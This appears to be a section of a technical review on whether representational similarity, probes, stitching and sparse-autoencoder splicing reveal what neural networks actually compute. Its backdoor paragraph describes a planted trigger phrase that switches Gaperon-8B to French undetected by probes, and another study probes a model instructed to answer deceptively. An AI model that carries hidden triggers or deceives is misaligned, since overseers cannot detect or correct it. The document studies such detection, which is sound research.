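Distances between representations can be misleading even when the network uses every feature involved. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

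Although the two features were equally important to the task, the easy one took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), put the shares at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features also took up less variance if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer had to report them later in its output.

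We can use these shares to calculate typical distances. Suppose the easy feature adds +3.16 or −3.16 to a state along one direction, and the hard feature adds +1 or −1 along another, so their variances are 10 and 1. If everything else in the state varies independently with a total variance of 9, the two features account for 50% and 5% of the total variance of 20.

Unrelated variation contributes 18 to the average squared distance between two states. A difference in the easy feature adds 40, and a difference in the hard feature adds 4.

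| Easy feature | Hard feature | Typical distance | Approximate cosine | Outputs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 4.2 | 0.55 | None |
| Same | Different | 4.7 | 0.45 | One |
| Different | Same | 7.6 | −0.45 | One |
| Different | Different | 7.9 | −0.55 | Both |

Two inputs that share the easy feature look close whether or not they share the hard one. Ordinary variation between pairs can hide the difference between 4.2 and 4.7, so an input's nearest neighbours will often have a different value of the hard feature. Yet the network always gives different answers for different values of that feature. The 2024 experiments found similar biases with cosine similarity.

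The later layers can make up for the smaller variance with larger weights. If they multiply the easy direction by 0.316 and the hard one by 1, both features change the output by the same amount. A distance based on the Jacobian would then be equally large for a difference in either feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks that seem to work like this. When they pushed states along each feature's direction, they could flip either answer without affecting the other, and much smaller pushes were enough for the hard feature.

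The bias is common but not universal. In one experiment, image classifiers with residual connections favoured shape over colour, although shape was harder to learn. Training with both Adam and dropout slightly reversed the bias in some small networks. The numbers above therefore illustrate the problem but can't be used to correct for it in other models.

A linear probe for the hard feature would succeed here, since the network's final layer separates the two values linearly, but the researcher would have to know what to look for. Methods that look for the largest sources of variation would find the easy feature and could miss the hard one. The same bias affects scores such as RSA that compare whole sets of representations. Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found.

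Comparing states within a smaller part of the space can help. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained linear maps that split the states of image models into one part for content and another for artistic style. An image's nearest neighbours in the content part tend to show the same scene, while those in the style part tend to share its style.

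### Probes and interventions on the same models

Recent studies often probe a model and intervene on the same activations. The largest mismatch between probing and intervention results is in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint on. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones.

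This suggests only that the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing the answer, not that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, the largest model's own answer scores reached an AUROC of 0.909 for the correct label, so its later layers must have used something related to that label. A replication on OLMo-2 models found a similar but weaker effect.

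In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into learned features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were shared between the two rankings.

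Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their effect on the answer changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The comparison also favored the shared features, because the researchers had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. So the probe had found some information that the model used, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected the answers most.

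Intervening on information that a probe can read can work in one model and fail in another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which process both images and text. Probes that used the full vector were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models, so their accuracy could not be used to identify which layers mattered. Probes limited to one direction also did better than chance in both. Intervening along one direction had the intended spatial effect in Chameleon, but neither that nor a broader intervention did in BAGEL.

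In other cases, later layers clearly do use information that a probe can read. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) replaced only the component of a state along a probe's direction. In one condition with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this worked much better than replacing the whole vector. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line before the model wrote it. Patching in the state from another prompt at the last word of the first line made Gemma-3-27B use that prompt's rhyme in up to 96% of runs and Qwen3-32B in up to 90%, compared with almost none in the controls. Those figures come from a single pair of rhyme words. The patch also replaced the entire vector, so the result is better evidence of the plan's location than of the model's use of the particular direction a probe would read.

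Probing and patching sometimes disagree because of where in the network they are applied. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the vectors at those positions strongly affected the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them.

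The architecture of some language models guarantees that certain states go unused. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) notes that the last 18 of Gemma-4-E4B-it's 42 layers reuse attention data from earlier layers. Later computation therefore never uses the states from layer 23 on, except at the last position. A probe may find information in these unused states, but two prompts that differed only in them would get the same next-token prediction.

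### Differences that a probe misses

A probe can also fail to separate two inputs that later layers treat very differently. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during training. When an English prompt ends with a particular three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French about 99% of the time.

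The researchers trained probes at every layer to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly throughout the network. But for English prompts with the trigger, they gave a probability of French near zero through most of the middle and late layers, as expected for ordinary English. Yet corrupting the state at the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. The last feedforward block turned the signal the probes had missed into French output and accounted for about 63% of the total effect.

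Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. They add that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to see, so the geometric explanation is less certain than the patching results. They also trained the probes on only 30 sentence pairs, none of which contained the trigger. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might well separate them, but a researcher could build that training set only after finding the trigger.

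Lampinen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which even a well-chosen probe would probably fail. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data without decrypting it, so every intermediate state carries the information the calculation needs in a form designed to be unreadable. This proves that a system can use information at every step that no simple probe can read, although such computation is too slow for many practical uses and nothing suggests that ordinary networks work this way.

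## What similarity scores over many inputs say about function

A similarity score is a single number that measures how similarly two networks, or two layers of one network, arrange a whole set of inputs. Unlike with a probe, the researcher doesn't have to choose one property to test for in advance. The usual formulas use only the representations, so a score need not reflect what the later layers do, though researchers often take a high score as evidence that two networks process information in similar ways.

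### Three common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks by measuring the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each. It then correlates the two sets of distances. The score is high if pairs that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing neural networks, uses dot products instead of distances. The researcher first subtracts the average vector from each network's representations. For every pair of inputs i and j, Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of their vectors in the first network, and Lᵢⱼ is their dot product in the second. Linear CKA is

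CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. This is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products. It is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 when the two arrangements have nothing in common.

Procrustes distance turns one set of vectors until it fits the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain:

d = min ‖B − RA‖², over all rotations and reflections R.

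Here A and B contain one column per input. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) centre both matrices and scale them to the same total size before comparing them, so the distance is between 0 and 2.

Rotating or reflecting all of a network's vectors together does not change these scores. Shifting or rescaling them all doesn't either, as long as RSA uses Euclidean distances and the researcher prepares the vectors for Procrustes as Ding and colleagues do. The scores are designed this way because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and two networks that start from different random weights rarely store the same information in the same coordinates.

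An older family of scores, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignores any stretching or skewing that a matrix could reverse. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such scores by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the argument that a linear layer placed next could undo the change. It also gives the objection that such a score can treat all representations of full rank as equivalent if the vectors have more coordinates than there are inputs.

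### High scores with badly matched inputs

A similarity score such as CKA compares how two networks represent many inputs. If CKA is exactly 1, the dot products between representations match across the two networks for every pair of inputs, up to a common factor, so two inputs that are close in one network are also close in the other. The score does not measure whether the later layers of either network process those two inputs the same way.

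Even when the score is only slightly below 1, a particular pair of inputs can be close in one network and far apart in the other. Suppose a network represents each of 5,000 cats by the number +1 and each of 5,000 dogs by −1. A second network does the same, except that it gives −1 to 100 of the cats and +1 to 100 of the dogs. CKA between the two networks is still 0.92. If only one cat and one dog change sides, it is 0.9992. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 inputs, so a few misplaced inputs have almost no effect on the score.

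Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a score for each input, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). It uses the same tables as CKA but compares them one row at a time:

PNKA(i) = cos(Kᵢ, Lᵢ).

The row Kᵢ contains the dot products between the first network's representation of input i and its representations of every input, and Lᵢ contains the same for the second network. In the example with 200 exchanged images, PNKA is −0.96 for those images and 0.96 for all the others, so the score distinguishes exactly the inputs that the two networks place differently.

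Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Earlier work had found CKA above 0.9 for such pairs in the second-to-last layer. Most of the 10,000 test images also had high PNKA, but an average of 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the labels of these low-scoring images. When the researchers distorted 10% of the test images, the distorted images scored lower than the rest.

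Images with high PNKA also had more of the same nearest neighbours in both networks. Retraining a network from different starting weights could therefore considerably change an explanation that shows a low-scoring image's nearest neighbours. That would be a reason to distrust the explanation as an account of the image, but each explanation could still be correct about its own network. Like CKA, PNKA doesn't involve the later layers.

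### Early tests against behaviour

By 2021 the popular similarity scores gave conflicting results on basic questions, such as whether two networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. Ding and colleagues therefore tested the scores against measurable differences between networks. They wanted a score to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay stable under changes that don't.

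In one test, researchers deleted the principal components of a BERT layer, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They counted the change as detectable once a similarity score showed a larger difference between the original and altered layers than between two networks with different starting weights. In the last layer, CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

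CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so deleting a low-variance feature can barely change the score. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an easy feature has a variance of 10, while a hard feature and nine other directions have a variance of 1 each. If the hard feature is deleted completely, later layers can report it no better than chance, but CKA between the old and new representations is still 0.995. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is also small, but as a share of the scale it is more than five times the drop in CKA.

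CCA had the opposite weakness because it gives weight to low-variance directions, which differ between training runs even when they matter little. Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models with different starting weights. A weighted version of CCA rated the two models' seventh layers as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer they compared it with in the same model.

Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score ranked networks by how much their behaviour differed, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

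| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer of BERT | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Starting weights and deleted components of BERT | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning BERT | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Seeds for training and fine-tuning BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 |
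| Seeds for training and fine-tuning BERT | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| Starting weights of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The scores correlated strongly with the accuracy of probes, but much less with how whole networks performed on unfamiliar data. The tests may explain part of this gap, since accuracy varied less between networks in the last three rows than on the misleading sentence pairs, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The high correlations with probe accuracy are also less relevant to function than they look, because a probe can read information that the network doesn't use.

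CKA can also change a lot when behaviour does not. Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can change it almost arbitrarily with little effect on what a network does, a result that Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey. In a simple linear example, a state has 100 independent directions with equal variance. If we multiply one of them by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that direction by 10, every output stays the same, but CKA between the old and new states is only 0.20.

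### Available information and used information

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, distinguished the information in a layer from the information the network uses. They disabled groups of units and measured how much this changed the network's performance and what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Every similarity score they tested was more sensitive to the decodable features than to the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better than CCA on average, but their advantage was smaller for network performance.

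*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain this mathematically. It considers a task that assigns a number to every input, and fits the best linear decoder for that task to each of two networks. The more the decoders' outputs agree, the more similar the networks are for that task. Averaging this agreement over many possible tasks gives several existing similarity scores exactly. A high score therefore means that newly fitted linear decoders would tend to produce similar results from both networks. But a network's own later layers may depend on a direction that contributes very little to this average.

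A high score is also weak evidence that two networks are organised the same way internally. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary networks for recognising handwritten digits with networks whose units formed clusters. Most units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to different degrees, while those in the clustered networks tended to respond sharply to one. Yet both kinds of network arranged the inputs in almost the same way, with RSA scores of 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the clustered ones, and a CKA score of 0.976 for both.

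### The ReSi benchmark

The most comprehensive comparison so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 24 similarity scores, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in behaviour between classifiers trained in the same way from different random seeds. One compares the classifiers' overall accuracy, and the other compares the probabilities they assign for each input, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

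The correlations below come from BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on photographs. Higher numbers mean that the score better predicted the difference in behaviour.

| Model | Difference in | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| BERT | Output probabilities | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18 | Output probabilities | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

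In BERT, the scores were somewhat related to the output probabilities but almost unrelated to accuracy. This is plausible because two classifiers can have equal accuracy and still make mistakes on different inputs. In GraphSAGE, a graph network, the correlations with output differences were higher, from 0.58 to 0.63 for these three scores.

Other tests used networks with known differences. In one, the experimenters added artificial cues to the training data that indicated the correct label with varying reliability. All three scores perfectly separated ResNet18 models that had learned to rely on these cues to different degrees. For BERT, they reached only 0.38 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No score performed well everywhere. CKA, for example, ranked first overall for language models, but eighth for image models and 11th for graph networks.

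Both tests against behaviour use representations from the last hidden layer, which has very little of the network after it. Scores from earlier layers could be even less informative about the output, because more processing follows, but these two tests can't show whether they are.

### When one function allows many representations

The benchmarks show that similarity scores often fail to follow function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly when this can happen in a network with two linear layers,

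h = W₁x and y = W₂h.

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state from h to Qh but leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. RSA and CKA stay the same if Q is a rotation, but both can change a great deal if Q stretches some directions more than others, as in the example where CKA fell to 0.20.

Two networks can also have the same W₁, and therefore identical hidden states for every input, but different matrices W₂. All similarity scores between their hidden layers are then perfect, although their outputs may have nothing in common. This is consistent with the rule that a single network gives the same output for identical states, because the two networks apply different W₂ to those states.

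Braun and colleagues described every way such a network can solve a task with the lowest possible error. If nothing else restricts the weights, the hidden states can take almost any arrangement that keeps the information needed for the task. They demonstrated this by choosing weights that made the hidden states form the outline of an elephant. A researcher can then learn very little about the task from the distances between hidden states.

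The freedom disappears if the network also has to tolerate random errors in its weights. Consider the smallest case, in which W₁ and W₂ are single numbers w₁ and w₂ whose product has to be 1, and the input is 1. If each weight has an independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the output is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the first term is 2σ². With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is about 100σ², although both networks compute the same function without noise. An error in w₂ has ten times the effect in the second network because it multiplies a hidden state ten times as large.

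For the full network, Braun and colleagues showed that suitably scaled noise in the weights adds a cost that depends on

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. The cost is lowest when the hidden states and the second layer's weights are as small as the task allows. All solutions that achieve this have the same hidden states up to rotation or reflection, so the task and the training data fix every distance between inputs. RSA then has a stable relation to function.

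Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, because it passes through the product W₂W₁, which stays the same however the mapping is split between the two layers. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the hidden states either, so two networks can generalise equally well and have very different representations.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift among solutions that compute the same function. RSA similarity between networks with unrestricted hidden states rose and fell unpredictably. It stayed constant between networks with restricted hidden states, but two networks with the same function still scored below 1 if their restrictions were of different kinds, for example if one minimised the size of its hidden states and the other the size of its weights.

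The exact theorems apply only to linear networks, but hidden activations in ReLU networks can also change without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also changed networks without changing any output, for example by adding hidden units with no outgoing connections. Such units can alter all the distances in a layer, though later layers never receive their values. Most of the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when they added noise to the weights.

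These results show which representations are possible, but not which ones training usually produces. Networks that start from small weights tend to learn compact solutions, and many training methods penalise large weights. This may be why separately trained networks often have similar representations. But a researcher who uses RSA as evidence about function needs a reason to think the networks being compared have compact solutions.

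### When similar outputs imply similar representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked the reverse question, whether models with nearly the same outputs must have similar representations. They considered models that compute

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

Here f(x) is the final vector for an input and g(y) is the vector the model uses to score an answer y. Most language models have this form, with y as the next token. Earlier work showed that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final vectors match up to an invertible linear map, provided the vectors span the whole space.

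Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can give almost equal probabilities without having similar representations. KL divergence gives little weight to improbable answers, so it can be small even when the models rank those answers differently. For example, if one classifier gives cat, dog and truck the logits 10, 2 and 0, and another gives them 10, 0 and 2, both give cat a probability of 99.96%, and the KL divergence is only 0.0006. But the first rates dog about seven times as likely as truck, and the second does the reverse.

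They built pairs of models that exchange whole clusters of representations in this way, then made the scoring vectors g(y) longer and longer.

| Length of scoring vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The canonical correlation between the two models' final vectors, which would be 1 if a linear map could turn one model's vectors into the other's, stayed near zero while their outputs became almost identical. Training can produce a milder mismatch between representations and outputs. Two image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 had a correlation of 0.55, and the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one but between automobiles and horses in the other. However, their output distributions were not especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

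To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between output distributions. It uses the variation in log probabilities, so unlikely answers have much more influence. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. The bound is useful only if it is below 1, which for a model with 4,096 coordinates requires ε to be below about 0.00012. Their image classifiers had only two coordinates and were still too far apart for the bound to be useful. The result covers only the final vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues note that extending it to earlier layers would need further theory.

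### Fitted and fixed readers

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. This is compatible with the finding that representations can match without the functions matching, because the two results define functional similarity differently.

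Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar if they contain the same information about the task. They test this with model stitching, which passes the states from one network through a newly fitted map, called a stitcher, and into the later layers of a second network. If the combined network performs as well as the second network did originally, the first network's states contain the information those layers need for the task.

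Their proof for networks is short. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two networks' states for the same input, and suppose that an invertible map ψ turns every z₁ into exactly the corresponding z₂. If h₂ stands for the later layers of the second network, then

h₂(ψ(z₁)) = h₂(z₂).

So ψ and its inverse are perfect stitchers, one in each direction. The later layers don't change, but placing ψ in front of them changes the function applied to the first network's states.

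Three small networks show the difference. Each has a state of two numbers, and its later layers output one of them.

| Network | State for one input | Number the later layers use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | First | 3 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | Second | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | Second | 1 |

Suppose network 2's states are always network 1's states rotated by a quarter turn, and network 3's states are always identical to network 1's. RSA and CKA are then 1 for every pair of networks, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Feeding network 1's state (3, 1) directly into the later layers of network 2 gives 1 instead of 3. A stitcher that first rotates the state by a quarter turn gives the correct output.

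Networks 1 and 3 are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because each one's states contain everything the other's later layers need. But their outputs for the same input are 3 and 1. Braun and colleagues call this representational similarity without functional similarity. Braun and colleagues compare the outputs that networks produce with their existing later layers, while Almudévar and Ortega ask what suitable later layers could extract from the states.

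When two inputs have nearby states in one network, the same fixed layers receive both states, with no stitching layer fitted in between. A proof about fitted readers therefore doesn't show that the network will process the inputs alike, just as a successful probe shows only that a reader exists. To guarantee that the later layers will process the inputs alike, we need a bound on how much those layers can amplify the difference between the states.

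The proof also requires an exact match, and similarity in practice is approximate. In the example where someone deletes the hard feature, the remaining state explains 95% of the original variance and CKA is 0.995, but no stitcher can recover that feature. Almudévar and Ortega tested approximate matches in 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. The probability that the stitched network kept more than 95% of its accuracy approached 1 as the share of variance that one state could explain in the other approached 1. They did not test transformers, and accuracy can miss changes on individual inputs.

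Whether two representations count as similar also depends on how flexible the stitcher is. In the same comparisons, maps that could stretch and skew the states always matched them at least as well as rotations with rescaling, which did at least as well as rotations alone. In simple feedforward networks, CKA and RSA correlated closely with the match achieved by rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937 and 0.912, respectively). Both scores therefore estimate how well a fairly rigid map could convert one set of states into the other. Later layers may work without such a close match, and many pairs of layers worked well when stitched despite a low similarity score.

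Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A layer's input can always replace its output if the layer itself serves as the stitcher, but the reverse may be impossible if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega often found this asymmetry, so they use the lower of the two results as their measure of functional similarity. RSA and CKA give the same number in both directions, so they can't detect the asymmetry.

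Direct comparisons confirm that similarity scores and stitching can disagree. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched image classifiers with affine maps and found that CKA did not reliably indicate how well the combined network would perform. Some combinations performed well even though their CKA values differed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) repeated the comparison with inputs built to produce almost the same states in the first network as ordinary test images do, much like the metamers of Feather and colleagues. On these inputs, too, CKA sometimes differed considerably from the stitching results.

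A high similarity score can also accompany a large loss of function, which is the more dangerous kind of disagreement. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied networks that label the parts of an image, comparing them before and after they learned new classes. With two training methods meant to prevent forgetting, CKA showed only small changes in the later part of the network. Stitching showed a severe loss of functional similarity there, even though it fits a map that could have corrected for the change.

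## Approximate copies of an activation put back into the network

Researchers can replace one of a network's activations with a slightly inaccurate copy and check whether later layers process it the same way. The copy usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This tests nearby states more directly than stitching, which needs two networks and a fitted map between them.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

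An SAE has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has coordinates. It describes each activation x by a list of strengths z, one per direction, and almost all of the strengths are zero. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b.

The encoder matrix W₁ computes a strength for every direction, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W₂ contains the directions, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the copy. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs use a ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which tends to make them too small.

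Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), k is 1, b is zero, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. For x = (3, 4.2), the strengths are 3, 4.2 and 5.16. The SAE keeps only the largest, so the copy is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128). The copy is 0.12 away from the original, about 2% of the original's length, and their cosine similarity is 0.9997. But the copy has lost the original's component along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). A later layer that multiplies this component by 100 would output 12 for the original and 0 for the copy.

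Splicing replaces x with x̂ and runs the rest of the model, which shows whether losses like this matter in practice. It directly tests the assumption that later layers process nearby states the same way, because training has made x̂ close to x, and the prompt and later layers are unchanged. Researchers usually splice in copies at every token position of one layer and measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

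### Copies and random vectors at the same distance

Researchers need a baseline as well as a KL divergence to tell whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful for their size. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared each copy with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and about two million tokens of text. Depending on the layer, the copies raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors.

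Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. SAEs with a penalty on strengths often produce copies that are too short, but correcting the length did not remove the gap. Gurnee also replaced the activation at only one position, so that the copy's errors could not reinforce one another across positions in a way that independent random errors would not. The copy still had more than twice the effect of a random vector on the prediction at that position. The gap was much smaller for copies of attention outputs, which had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of a random vector, possibly because they replace one layer's contribution and not the running total of all earlier layers.

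It was unclear whether this result counted against SAEs. They may have left out whole features that the model needed, which would explain the gap. But the gap would also appear if an SAE had found the model's real features, because its errors would tend to lie along those features, where later layers are sensitive, while a random vector would spread its effect thinly over all of them.

The random vectors were also a weak baseline because they pointed in all directions equally, while real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. For example, if 10 of GPT-2's 768 directions had a variance of 100 and the rest had a variance of 1, a random vector would have about 1.3% of its squared length in those ten directions, compared with about 57% for a vector drawn with the same variances as the activations. If later layers mainly use those ten directions, the two vectors will have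 very different effects even at the same length.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison later in 2024 with better-matched directions. They drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, took the difference between them, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. They also tried differences between two unrelated real activations. Ordinary random vectors again had much less effect than the copies, but the matched vectors came much closer. At the layer they studied most, the seventh of twelve, the average effects of the copies and the matched vectors were nearly equal for most SAEs. At other layers the copies sometimes had more effect than the matched vectors and sometimes less. They could not explain this variation.

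They concluded that SAE errors are not abnormally harmful. This is a fair reading of the averages, but an error that matches the baseline can still be harmful. An SAE is supposed to keep what matters in an activation, so one might hope that its errors would do less damage than a difference between two unrelated activations. The comparison also averages over two million tokens, which hides variation between individual cases. When Gurnee drew 500 random vectors for each of several individual tokens, some copies had an ordinary effect and many had a far larger one.

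In both experiments, one vector could change the output several times as much as another at exactly the same distance from the activation. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of an SAE's error alone how much the later layers will respond to it.

### When the size of the error is still informative

SAE errors are partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the errors of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs from the original activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the squared size of the error even better, often explaining more than 80% of its variance. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

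Engels and colleagues then split each error into a part the map could predict and a part it could not. They added each part back to the copy separately and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Each part repaired roughly as much as expected from its size. So within the errors of these SAEs, size was a reasonable guide to the effect on predictions, even though direction matters greatly when comparing SAE errors with arbitrary vectors.

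Similarly, when Gao and colleagues varied only the number of directions in the dictionary, KL divergence fell smoothly with squared error. Distance is therefore useful for comparing SAEs of one design on one layer. It is less useful across designs, since TopK SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than other types with the same squared error.

### Activations assembled from SAE directions

A copy could also fail because its parts don't belong together. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 Small responds to activations they assembled from an SAE's dictionary the same way it responds to real ones.

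They encoded a real activation from an early layer and replaced each active direction with another that is active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. In a more careful version, they also chose replacements with about the same cosine similarities to the strongest direction as the originals had.

The researchers first moved real activations toward these synthetic ones and recorded where the last layer's vector changed fastest. They then moved the synthetic activations in random directions to see whether these had activation plateaus around them like those around real activations.

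| Type of activation | Distance moved toward it at the fastest change | Plateau around it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 | Flattest |
| Synthetic, matched on frequency and geometry | 21.7 | About the same as for random points |
| Synthetic, matched on frequency only | 24.8 | Least flat |
| Random points with the statistics of real activations | 26.2 | Less flat than for real activations |

The more careful synthetic activations behaved much like real ones in the first test but did no better than random points in the second. An activation can therefore contain plausible directions at plausible strengths and still lack the stability of a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the SAE's ordinary copying error contributed very little to the missing stability. Their recipe ignores which directions tend to be active together, which may be part of the reason. They tested only one layer, and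 only the last position of ten-token prompts.

They measured Euclidean distance at the last layer because KL divergence can make a plateau seem to appear. When they moved activations in a straight line just before the model converts them into logits, with no later layers to correct anything, the KL curve still looked like a step. The quadratic formula for small changes predicts this. Halving a small change in the logits cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the KL curve starts out flat even if the logits change steadily. A low KL divergence after splicing is therefore good evidence that the predictions are similar, but it only weakly supports the claim that later layers have removed the error.

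### When one direction dominates the distance

In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation at the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs copy it unusually well, as measured by squared error relative to always using the average activation. Yet in those layers, replacing first-token activations with their copies led to significantly worse predictions than doing the same at other positions.

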